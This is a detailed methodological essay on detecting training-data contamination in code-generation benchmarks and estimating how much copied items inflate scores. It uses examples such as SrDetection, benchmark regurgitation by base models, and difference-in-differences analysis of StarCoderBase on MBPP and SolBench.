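Deciding from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data is called membership inference. For code, as *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) explains, detectors commonly use perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds each token on average. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(token | the tokens before it)).

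A model's perplexity on a piece of code is lower when the model gives the code's tokens higher probabilities. It is 4 if every token gets a probability of 1/4, and 2 if every token gets 1/2. Code from the training data tends to have a lower perplexity than unseen code, but a simple getter has a low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it. To choose a threshold for flagging code as seen, an auditor needs similar code that the model definitely hasn't trained on, and widespread copying makes such code hard to find.

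*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares each item with altered versions of itself instead of using a threshold. A language model writes ten variants with different function and variable names, and new example inputs and outputs where the task has them. If the original has a lower perplexity than all ten, SrDetection counts it as leaked. For example, the function `shipWithinDays` had a perplexity of 1.71, while its variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76.

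If the model's probabilities are not available, SrDetection gives the model the beginning of each version and measures the share of seven-token runs in the output that also occur in the true continuation. The original must have the highest share. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a related test that generates many completions of one beginning and compares each with the real text.

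To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues trained two models further on half of a set of APPS problems, mixed with five times as much ordinary web text. They then tried to tell this half from the other. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the seen and unseen classes, for which random guessing gives about 50:

| Passes over the problems | Qwen2.5-7B, probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B, text only | Llama-3.1-8B, text only |
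|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

After one pass, the text-only version was hardly better than guessing, which seriously limits its use on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. The experiment also tested the models right after they had trained on the problems, when any trace of the problems should be strongest.

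Even these results are probably too favourable. Before training, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original version already had the lowest perplexity, to exclude problems the models might have seen before. This also removed problems that would have caused false alarms. An original can be easier to predict because a programmer chose natural names, while the variants have clumsier ones. For example, the variant shown for `shipWithinDays` renames the function to `getMinimumDaysForShipping` and changes `left` to `left_limit`.

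If the original and its variants were all equally natural, the original would come first by chance in 1 case out of 11, or 9%. For StarCoder2-3B, SrDetection flagged 58.2% of BigCodeBench. But BigCodeBench came out in June 2024, about four months after StarCoder2, so the model can't have trained on the published benchmark. It may have trained on the same or similar code elsewhere, or the original names may just be more natural. Li and colleagues take the high rate as a sign of leakage that searches for overlapping text would miss, but their experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

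For the same model, SrDetection flagged only 6.7% of HumanEval and 5.7% of MBPP, no more than chance would produce. Riddell and colleagues had found perfect matches for about a fifth of each benchmark in the training data of the first StarCoder models. StarCoder2's developers may have filtered their data better, or a few scattered copies may leave too little trace for SrDetection to find.

### Looking for sudden drops

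A model that has memorised an answer may fail abruptly when the question changes slightly. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Learned or Memorized?* to compare eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They made five increasingly altered versions of each input. For tasks described in words, they had a language model paraphrase the description. For tasks that started from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. They sampled three answers to each version and measured how close each answer came to the reference answer.

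An item's sensitivity is the largest drop in performance from one level of alteration to the next. Suppose a model's scores on the original and the five altered versions are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34. The sensitivity is 0.50, which suggests memorisation. If the scores instead fall from 0.90 to 0.40 in steps of 0.10, the sensitivity is only 0.10, even though the total loss is almost as large.

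StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, far above the other models. Djiré and colleagues note that its training data included APPS, so the measure seems to have worked here. Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, had a sensitivity of only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks, even though many researchers suspect that models have trained on it. CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, stayed below 0.1 for every model.

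Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns in these two benchmarks instead of memorising them. But Wu and colleagues found 72% of Defects4J's repairs in version 2 of The Stack, so low sensitivity doesn't mean that a benchmark is absent from public training data. Djiré and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model trained on very many copies of an item may learn to tolerate small changes around it without learning anything more general.

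Tests that measure exposure by renaming variables have a particular problem with copied functions. When 300 projects copy a function and some of them rename its variables, a model learns that the names don't matter, so renaming them again in a test has little effect. The measure could therefore give its lowest values for some of the functions that programmers copy most.

High values are ambiguous too. All the models were sensitive when they had to write tests for a program, with typical values of 0.4 to 0.7, but this may only mean that the task is hard. Random variable names also remove information that any reader of code would use. The study had no models with fully known training data, so it can't give an error rate for either kind of mistake.

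### Letting a model continue the test

The strongest evidence comes from models that write out test items that were not in their prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model usually continues with more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers compared these with the rest of the test set, leaving out anything that had been in the prompt.

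For HumanEval, they counted a match only if the output contained the complete signature and description of another problem, followed by its reference solution. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept renamed variables or alternative solutions.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
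| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. A model could hardly have inferred the order or the misspelling. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports similar evidence for that benchmark. Every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

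Qin and colleagues also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every item with a detected leak as wrong. On HumanEval, this lowered ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7% and MiMo's from 98.8% to 25.8%. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The adjusted score is a lower limit rather than an estimate of a model's ability, since the model might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

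Low rates in this test are hard to interpret. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions, yet ERNIE's rate on it was only 6.1%. Checking only HumanEval+ would have missed most of the exposure. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data was clean.

When test items resemble each other, a model can also produce a match without having seen the item in training. WinoGrande, a language benchmark, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can work out the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of it, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of a leak. SolBench could have the same problem, since many of its functions share a signature with another item.

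### Test item, another copy or similar code

When a model reproduces a widely copied function, it may have trained on the published test item, on another copy in public code, or on enough similar code to work out the function. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily these explanations can be confused. The researchers trained language models and collected 50-token passages from the training data that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

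The new models could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. Many of these passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data or shared shorter pieces of text with it, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages that overlapped only in part, the share fell to about 1%. So most of the completions had depended on related text still in the training data. The experiment used general text, but copied code also has many near-duplicates and predictable patterns.

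The tests differ in which of the three explanations they can separate:

| Test | A positive result points to | A negative result doesn't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| BenchChecker's repository test | Training on the repository or on code it shares with other projects | Training on functions without rare, repeated words |
| SrDetection | Training on the original wording in any copy, or unusually natural names | Training on renamed copies, or on too few copies to leave a trace |
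| Sensitivity to changes | Dependence on particular wording, or a poor grasp of the task | Training on many slightly different copies |
| Continuing the test set in order | Training on the published benchmark | Training on copies elsewhere, or on items that the prompt didn't elicit |

Only the last of these can distinguish the published test item from another copy, and it must be used carefully when the functions were mined from public code. A Solidity library may define `add`, `sub`, `mul` and `div` in that order, and thousands of contracts may include it, so a model that writes `sub` after `add` could be reproducing the library. If the model writes functions from unrelated contracts in the order they appear in SolBench's file, the benchmark is the more likely source.

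The benchmark's release date offers a simpler way to separate the two. A model whose training ended before Chen and colleagues published SolBench can't have trained on their file of test items. If SrDetection still flags many of the functions for that model, the remaining explanations are copies in public contracts, similar code, or names that were easy to predict anyway. As with semantic duplicates, newly written functions in the same style could serve as a control, and the share of them flagged would give the false alarm rate.

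None of these tests can prove that a model never trained on a function. For SolBench, dates can provide better evidence if the auditor checks them for every known copy. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can alter a contract once it is on Ethereum, so its functions were written no later than its deployment date. An auditor can search for the earliest contract that contains each test function, or a near-duplicate of it, and compare that contract's deployment date with the model's cutoff. A function with no earlier copy on Ethereum could still come from an undeployed GitHub project.

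## Estimating how much the copies raised the score

Overlap is a share of test items, while inflation is a number of points in the score, and one doesn't determine the other. A model might have solved many of the copied functions anyway, especially if programmers copied them because they were short and general. Let *o* be the overlap, *a* the model's accuracy on the copied items, and *b* the accuracy the same model would have had on those items if it had never trained on copies of them. Then

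inflation = *o* × (*a* − *b*).

The overlap and the reported score are not enough to work out how much the copies raised the score. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's functions have copies in the training data, and a model solves 90% of those functions. The copies raised its overall score by 1.25 percentage points if it would have solved 85% of them without the copies, and by 15 points if it would have solved only 30%.

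If the training corpus is open, an auditor can measure *o* and *a*. But *b* describes a model that nobody trained, so the auditor has to estimate it, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Removing the copied items

The simplest method is to delete every item that has a match in the training data and recalculate the score. Riddell and colleagues did this for models from 2023 or earlier, all far weaker than current ones. StarCoderBase was trained on The Stack, while Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

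| Model and benchmark | All items | Without perfect matches | Without matches above 90 | Without matches above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B, MBPP | 41.6% | 33.8% | 32.5% | 29.7% |
| Pythia-12B, MBPP | 17.8% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B, MBPP | 19.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B, HumanEval | 30.5% | 22.6% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| Pythia-12B, HumanEval | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
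| CodeGen-NL-16B, HumanEval | 14.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |

Removing the perfect matches lowered StarCoderBase's MBPP score by 7.8 points. To see what this figure assumes, let *u* be the accuracy on the unmatched items. The full score is *o* × *a* + (1 − *o*) × *u*, so

full score − *u* = *o* × (*a* − *u*).

This is the formula for inflation with *u* in place of *b*. Removing the copied items therefore estimates inflation correctly only if they are exactly as hard as the rest.

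The HumanEval results suggest that difficulty varies with similarity. StarCoderBase solved 15 of the 99 problems that remain after removing those with matches above 90. Lowering the threshold to 80 removes another 39 problems, of which it solved three (8%). It solved 12 of the other 60 (20%), and this higher rate on problems with no close match is hard to explain by exposure.

Riddell and colleagues also suggest that contamination may account for much of StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP, which falls from 23.8 points on all tasks to 13.9 points after the strictest removal. But they removed different tasks for each model. After the removal, StarCoderBase scored 29.7% on about 246 tasks, and Pythia scored 15.8% on about 443. A fair comparison would use the same remaining tasks for both.

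The unadjusted score drops that Wu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified have the same weakness, as does the gap that Zhou and colleagues found on APPS.

The Anti-Hack score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* goes further, since it amounts to setting *b* to zero. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the MBPP tasks that had a perfect match, so this would give an inflation of 0.208 × 71.2, or 14.8 points, which is the most the copies could have added through those tasks.

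### Correcting for difficulty with another model

A better estimate of *b* needs some measure of how hard the copied items are for a model that hasn't trained on them. Riddell and colleagues had such a model, because CodeGen-NL trained on the Pile and only 2 of the 104 MBPP tasks with a perfect match in StarCoderBase's data also had one in the Pile. They tested both models on the same two groups of tasks:

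| Model | 104 tasks matched in StarCoderBase's data | Other 396 tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% | +37.4 points |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 11.5% | 21.7% | −10.2 points |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the 104 tasks, so they seem to be harder than the rest. If StarCoderBase had never trained on the copies, it should have done worse on them too. Assuming it would have lost the same 10.2 points, its accuracy would have been 33.8 − 10.2, or 23.6%. The effect of the copies on these tasks is then

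37.4 − (−10.2) = 71.2 − 23.6 = 47.6 points.

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The 104 tasks make up 20.8% of the test, so the inflation of the whole score is

0.208 × 47.6 ≈ 9.9 points.

Without the copies, StarCoderBase would have scored about 31.7% instead of 41.6%, a difference of about 9.9 points. Removing the copied tasks from the benchmark gave an estimate of only 7.8 points because the remaining tasks were easier.

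If the four accuracies are treated as independent, sampling error gives the effect a 95% range of about 35 to 60 points, which puts the inflation between 7 and 12.5 points. The smaller versions of the two models give a lower estimate. StarCoderBase-7B scored 63.5% and 30.3% on the two groups, and CodeGen-NL-6B scored 11.5% and 16.9%, for an effect of 38.6 points and inflation of about 8 points.

The method assumes that the same tasks are harder for both models, and that they lower both models' scores by the same number of points. The second assumption is doubtful because a weak model has fewer points to lose. CodeGen-NL's solve rate on the copied tasks was about half its rate on the others. If StarCoderBase's rate had fallen by the same proportion instead of the same number of points, it would have solved about 18% of the copied tasks, and the inflation would be 11.1 points. A calculation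 with odds gives 10.8 points. The choice of scale therefore matters less here than the sampling error.

The control model's training data should also contain no copies of the tasks in either group. Besides the two shared tasks, the Pile had matches for 16 of the other 396, which may have raised CodeGen-NL's score on those 396. Based on its reported accuracies, leaving out all 18 tasks would put the effect between 46 and 51 points, so the two models' data was separate enough for this estimate.

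Missed copies are a bigger problem. Only perfect matches count as copied, so the 396 other tasks include some with lightly edited copies in the training data. If those copies helped StarCoderBase too, the estimate is too low. The estimate also excludes any general improvement from the copies, such as the gains on unseen tasks that Spiesberger and colleagues found after training on semantic duplicates.

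### Why HumanEval doesn't allow this comparison

On HumanEval, StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the 31 problems matched in its training data and 22.6% of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved 48.4% and 6.8% of the same two groups, so the difference in differences is close to zero. This is weak evidence that the copies had no effect, because CodeGen-NL had probably trained on about half of the 31 problems too. Its training data, the Pile, had matches for 16 of them. CodeGen-NL's higher accuracy on the 31 could come from easier problems, its own exposure, or both.

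The reported totals allow a rough check. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 problems matched in StarCoderBase's data, 12 of the 20 matched in the Pile, and 24 of all 164 problems. Only four problems were matched in the Pile alone, so at least 8 of the 12 solved problems matched in the Pile were also matched in StarCoderBase's data. CodeGen-NL therefore solved 3 to 7 (20% to 47%) of the 15 problems matched only in StarCoderBase's data. It solved at most 9 (7%) of the 129 problems with no match in either corpus.

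So even the copied problems that CodeGen-NL had probably not seen were easier for it than the uncopied ones, though 15 problems are too few to be sure. On MBPP the copied tasks were harder. Removing copied problems may therefore understate or overstate the inflation, depending on the benchmark. Many of SolBench's functions are probably general-purpose helpers, so it may be more like HumanEval than MBPP.

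### Popularity before and after the cutoff date

Without access to the training data, researchers can't sort items into copied and uncopied ones, but they can count how often each item appears in public. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021. They used problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

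For each problem, they counted how often its title or number appeared in GitHub repositories that mentioned the site. If training on copies helps, a model should do better on popular problems only if they were published before the cutoff. If popular problems are just easier, the model should do better on them in both periods. The newer problems therefore serve as a control, as CodeGen-NL did above.

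Roberts and colleagues fitted a regression of the following form, with different coefficients for the two periods:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × log(GitHub mentions).

Here *p* is the probability of passing a test case, and difficulty is the site's rating of the problem. The table shows exp(*β*₂), the factor by which the odds of passing change when the logarithm of the number of mentions rises by one. A value of 1 means no association.

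| Model and site | Before the cutoff (95% range) | After the cutoff (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | No problems solved |

The result for GPT-4 on Codeforces fits the contamination explanation well, since the association disappears after the cutoff. The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker because the two ranges overlap. All the Codeforces ranges are probably too narrow, because the regression counts each test case as a separate trial. Some problems have more than 500 test cases, and a program that passes one of them is likely to pass others.

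On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems. A regression can't find an association with popularity when every answer is wrong, so the last column can't show whether popularity mattered for them. The complete failure is still suspicious, because the models had to give the final number without writing a program, which is very hard to do except from memory. The newer problems may also have been harder in ways the ratings didn't capture.

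The estimated effect on Codeforces is small. If the regression used natural logarithms, going from 10 mentions of a problem's title to 1,000 multiplies GPT-4's odds of passing by 1.045^4.6, or about 1.22. That would raise a pass rate of 30% to about 34%. However, a mention of the title isn't necessarily a copy of the solution, and a noisy measure of exposure tends to make the estimated effect too small. The models were no better at recalling the titles of popular problems than those of obscure ones, which is some evidence against word-for-word memorisation of the problem pages.

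This design estimates how the score changes with the number of copies. To estimate how much the copies inflated the score, an auditor would have to extrapolate to zero copies, where the relationship may have a different shape.

### Training with and without the copies

The most direct way to find *b* is to train a second model without the copies. Allamanis came close to this in 2019. He trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript files, using data that included duplicates, and tested it on two versions of the test set. Its accuracy was 55.1% on the version that included files with a copy in the training set and 49.1% on the version without them. Its accuracy on identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, was 17.7% and 8.6% respectively.

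Each pair of figures comes from one model scored on two test sets, so these are removal estimates. Allamanis also trained a network on data without duplicates, and it scored 49.2% on the clean test set. The extra copies in the training data had therefore made almost no difference to how well the first network predicted new code. But he doesn't report the second network's score on the copied files, which would have given *b*, so some of the six-point gap could exist because those files were easier to predict.

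He repeated the comparison with other models and tasks:

| Task | Measure | With copied test items | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a Java method from its body | F1 score | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| Naming JavaScript variables | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Completing JavaScript identifiers | Accuracy | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Completing JavaScript text strings | Accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| Describing a Python function | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 |

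BLEU scores an output from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference text. The largest drops were for names and strings, which a model can hardly infer from general knowledge of the language. Allamanis also found that the gap grew with the size of the first network.

Hernández López and colleagues trained models with and without the copies. They first looked for near-duplicates between CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions often used for pretraining, and five smaller datasets used for fine-tuning and testing. CodeSearchNet contained near-duplicates of 22.8% of the items in CodeTrans, 15.0% in Python-150, 13.8% in TL-CodeSum and less than 5% in each of the other two.

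They then built two pretraining sets of about 129,000 functions each. Both contained the same 100,000 functions. One added the 29,000 functions that overlapped with the smaller datasets, and the other added 29,000 that didn't, so that the amount of data was equal. They pretrained one "leaky" and one "non-leaky" model for each type of task, fine-tuned both on the same data, and tested them only on the overlapping test items. The table shows how many points higher the leaky model scored, in BLEU for the first three tasks and in a measure of search ranking for the last:

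| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# (CodeTrans) | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Describing Python functions (Python-150) | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Describing Java methods (TL-CodeSum) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Finding Python functions (Python-150) | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves them fixed and trains small matrices to add to them, and prefix tuning trains only extra vectors in each layer. All the differences were statistically significant except the first two in the column for full fine-tuning. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that lighter methods preserve more of what the model memorised in pretraining. In a further test on code search, the leaky model's advantage also tended to grow as they froze more of its layers.

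Only part of each test set overlapped, so the copies would inflate a full score by less than these differences. For code translation, 22.4% of the test items had copies, so a difference of 11.25 points would inflate the full score by about 2.5 points, and a difference of 0.14 by about 0.03.

The 11.25 is odd because the pretraining data contained no C#, so the leaky model was pretrained on the Java code but not the translations. Its pretraining data also included copies of items from the fine-tuning sets, so it may have gained from training on similar code as well as from recall of particular test items. Comparing both models on the test items without copies, for every method, would help separate these two effects.

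### Seeing the question with its answer

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, asked which parts of a test item have to be in the training data. An item that asks for a function that averages a list has a description as its input and code as its output. They distinguish four kinds of exposure:

| Exposure | What the training data contains | Change in score for LLaMA and StarCoder |
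|---|---|---|
| Input only | The description without the code | −3.1% to +3.6% |
| Output only | The code without the description | −0.9% to +2.9% |
| Unpaired | Both, but in separate places | −1.8% to +1.8% |
| Paired | The description followed by the code | +4.1% to +16.9% |

The changes are relative differences in BLEU and METEOR, a similar measure that also accepts synonyms. Only the changes for paired exposure were statistically significant. With paired exposure, StarCoder scored 35.3 BLEU when writing Java from a description, compared with 32.8 on the control items.

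The researchers couldn't retrain models of this size, so they took test items from the published training data and made control items by renaming the variables and functions. The control items are still near-duplicates of code the model trained on, which biases the estimated effect downward. If the new names are less natural, the control items are also harder, which biases the estimate upward.

Each group had only 100 items, and the significance tests compared five runs on the same items. The tests therefore measure how much the model's output varies from run to run and don't show whether another 100 items would give the same result. The rows also cover different tasks. For the two large models, the study tested unpaired exposure only on translation between programming languages and paired exposure only on writing and describing code.

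The team could control the training data for smaller models. They pretrained GPT-2 (150 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million), replacing some of the training data with test items. After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes, neither model gained significantly from any kind of exposure to the test items. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2's BLEU score for writing Java was 4.7 with paired exposure and 2.2 without it. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the difference generally faded after the first few passes.

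### Random assignment

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) designed a cleaner experiment, with tasks that a model can't solve without the leaked information. Each of 2,048 new Python or SQL tasks offered four values to put into a program, and a private list determined which one was correct. Singh split the tasks into two balanced halves and fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the answers to each half. For every task, one copy had trained on the answer and the other hadn't, so differences in task difficulty cancelled out.

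| Model | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +3.2 points | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.7 points | +4.3 points |

The gains were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and they stayed between 2.8 and 5.6 points when he changed the names and structure of the data. This supports the view that a copy can raise the score even when the test item looks different from it.

The size of the gains doesn't carry over to copied functions, however. When the models hadn't seen the answer, they could only guess and scored about 25%, whereas a model can often write a helper function it hasn't seen. The gains also depended on Singh's settings, such as repeating each training record 32 times and reducing the strength of the fine-tuned weights. An auditor could still use the design by splitting a set of real functions in the same way and training an open model on copies of each half.

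### Why the estimates differ

Fine-tuning explains most of the results that showed little or no effect. Hernández López and colleagues and Yang, Lin and colleagues both found that long training on the test task hides much of the benefit of earlier exposure. In both studies, the fine-tuning data closely resembled the test. People usually test general models on mined benchmarks without task-specific fine-tuning, so the results for GPT-2 without fine-tuning and for the two large models are more relevant.

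The results on exposure to code alone seem to conflict. Riddell and colleagues searched only for solutions, and their data implies an effect of nearly 48 points on the matched tasks, while Yang, Lin and colleagues found no significant effect from code without its description. The matched solutions may often have come with a comment or an informative function name, which would make the exposure closer to seeing code paired with its description. The scoring also differed, since Riddell and colleagues ran the code while Yang, Lin and colleagues compared its text with a reference. A small improvement in the text can make a failing program work.

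A model trained on copies of the functions in a mined benchmark has nearly always seen each prompt together with the function body, because the two come from adjacent lines of the same code. Even a copy without its comment still has the signature. Yang, Lin and colleagues found an effect in large models under these conditions.

The effect of duplication also depends on the type of task. Allamanis found the largest effects for names, but remembering the original names of local variables helps little on SolBench, which tests only behaviour. Remembering which of the contract's own variables and functions to use could still help.

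Repetition affects scores as well as memorisation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, while more fresh data reduced the effect. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of contamination also grew with repetition. The effect of 144 repetitions, the most tested, was still significant after a long period of further training without the test items. The fewest repetitions also had a significant effect, but intermediate numbers didn't, which the paper attributes to differences between the groups of questions. Unequal difficulty can therefore look like contamination even in a planned experiment.

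### What this means for current models

Larger models memorise more, but they also solve more tasks without any copies. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the inflation can be at most

*o* × (1 − *b*).

If a current model would solve 95% of the copied functions anyway, copies can't add more than five points to its score, even with an overlap of 100%. StarCoderBase would have solved only about 24% of its copied MBPP tasks, so copies could raise its score much more. The ten-point estimate for StarCoderBase is therefore a poor guide to how much copies help current models on easy functions. On harder benchmarks, where *b* is low, copies could still add a lot.

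In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the Anti-Hack adjustment lowered some models' averages much more than others'. It took 16.6 points off ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average, but only 5.0 off MiMo-V2.5's, 1.5 off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 1.3 off Hy3-preview's.

The same paper also tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pass@1 fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with the models depending on familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. As with MBPP, measuring how much harder would require a model that had never trained on the originals.

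If a model trained on all of DISL, the dataset behind SolBench, then no uncopied SolBench items remain, so an auditor cannot rescore the model without the copied items or compare its scores on seen and unseen ones. The auditor could still compare scores on functions with different copy counts if a second model trained on little Solidity is available as a control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 92% of the functions with more than 100 copies and 80% of those with only one, a gap of 12 points. If the control model solves 55% and 50%, the most-copied functions are about five points easier to begin with. The other seven points are an estimate of what the additional copies contributed. This estimate leaves out the effect of the first copy, and measuring that would require training a model without any copies.

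## Judging whether heavy reuse makes the score relevant to practice

Chen and colleagues accept that overlap with training data may have inflated the models' scores on SolBench. They argue that performance on the benchmark still "remains a strong indicator" of how effective a model is in practice, because a duplication rate of 86.85% shows how common reuse is in real development.

The argument takes up only two sentences of their paper and leaves several steps unstated. In full, it would go roughly like this:

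1. The duplication rate shows that Solidity developers reuse functions all the time.
2. Developers who use a model will therefore often ask it for functions that already exist in other contracts.
3. SolBench tests such functions in roughly the proportions in which developers need them.
4. A correct function is just as useful if the model recalled it from its training data.

The argument that heavy reuse makes the score relevant to practice has some merit, but the duplication rate supports each of its steps less well than it seems to. A test should resemble the work whose outcome it predicts. Driving tests, for example, take place on ordinary roads, and nobody minds that learners have practised on them. If developers mostly need common functions, a benchmark of unusual ones would be a poor guide to how much a model helps them.

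### What a copy records

Solidity developers reuse a lot of code. In a survey described in *Smart Contract Security* (2021), 58% of respondents said they frequently reuse code from reliable sources. *Code cloning in smart contracts* (Kondo, Oliva and colleagues, 2020) compared 33,073 contracts with OpenZeppelin, a project that publishes standard contracts and libraries for others to build on. About a third of the contracts' code blocks (whole libraries, interfaces or component contracts) were identical to OpenZeppelin's, according to a summary in *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts on the Ethereum Platform* (Khan, David and colleagues, 2022). Developers have good reason to prefer proven code, since they can't correct a contract once it is on the blockchain.

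But the duplication rate counts copies of a function, not decisions to reuse it. A developer can import SafeMath, a library of arithmetic functions such as `add` and `sub`, with a single line. The contracts that Khan and colleagues studied appear on Etherscan in flattened form, as one file that contains the contract and everything it imports, so a census counts every SafeMath function in that file as a copy.

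DISL, SolBench's source, excludes only some of these copies. According to *FLAMES* (2025), DISL was built by splitting 3,298,271 contracts into 12,931,943 files and keeping the 514,506 distinct ones. This removes extra copies of a library that has its own file, but leaves those inside flattened contracts, because the developer's own code makes the whole file distinct.

Templates have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues found 20 versions of one token contract in their data, and the two they show differ only in the token's symbol and total supply. Suppose 100 developers take a template with 20 commented functions and change only the token's name at the top. Their 100 files are all distinct, but they contain only 20 distinct functions out of 2,000, so the duplication rate is 99%. Yet each developer chose to copy only once, and none of them needed a function written.

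Java programmers also copy functions in groups. *JC-Finder* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched 1,000 GitHub projects for copied functions, leaving out trivial ones such as getters. Of the copied functions that called others in the same class (a unit of related functions and data), 76% were copied along with all the functions they called. When two classes shared copied functions, these made up over half of the two classes' combined functions in 81% of cases.

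Bulk copying is still evidence of demand. A developer who copies a token template needs a working transfer function and, without the template, might have asked a model for one. Programmers also choose single functions to copy. When Gharehyazie and colleagues inspected 90 clones shared between Java projects, they classed 38% as fragments and 28% as whole methods that programmers had reused to implement similar functionality. One method for opening a network connection was identical in three Android projects.

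But a function can remain common in public code after developers have less need for it. SafeMath protects against overflow, an error in which a number becomes too large for its variable and wraps round to a small one. Solidity has checked for this by default since version 0.8, as *Bridging the Gap* (2025) notes, so most new contracts no longer need the library. Sannini and colleagues found that 82% of the contracts in their recent data used version 0.8. SolBench draws on contracts going back to the start of Ethereum, so some of its most-copied functions may be ones few developers would write today.

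Copies also don't show that anyone uses the code. *Maintaining Smart Contracts on Ethereum* (2020) cites a study by Kiffer and colleagues in which 1.2 million contracts fell into only 5,877 groups with very similar compiled code, and over 60% of contracts had never received a call. Reuse is clearly common, but 86.85% is a poor estimate of how often a developer needs a person or a model to write a function that already exists.

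### Whether developers would ask a model for common code

Allamanis proposes deciding whether duplicates belong in a test by asking what code people will use the tool on. His example of where they do belong is deobfuscation, which means restoring meaningful names to code in which someone has replaced them with names such as `a` and `b`. The makers of JSNice, a deobfuscation tool, told him that users often submit files that bundle several projects and libraries. Developers use different versions of the same libraries, so the tool has to handle them all. Removing duplicates from the test would leave out a large part of the code people use it on.

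Code completion is his example of the opposite case. Developers who want to reuse code paste it instead of typing it, so a tool that suggests the next token as they type rarely has to predict copied code.

Taken literally, this example counts against Chen and colleagues, because SolBench is a completion test. But Allamanis wrote in 2019 about tools that suggested one token at a time. Current models write whole functions from a comment, and a developer might ask a model for a function instead of looking for one to paste. Some of the copying he excluded may therefore now be a task that developers give to models. His principle still holds, but applying it requires knowing what developers ask for now, and copies in old contracts are weak evidence of that.

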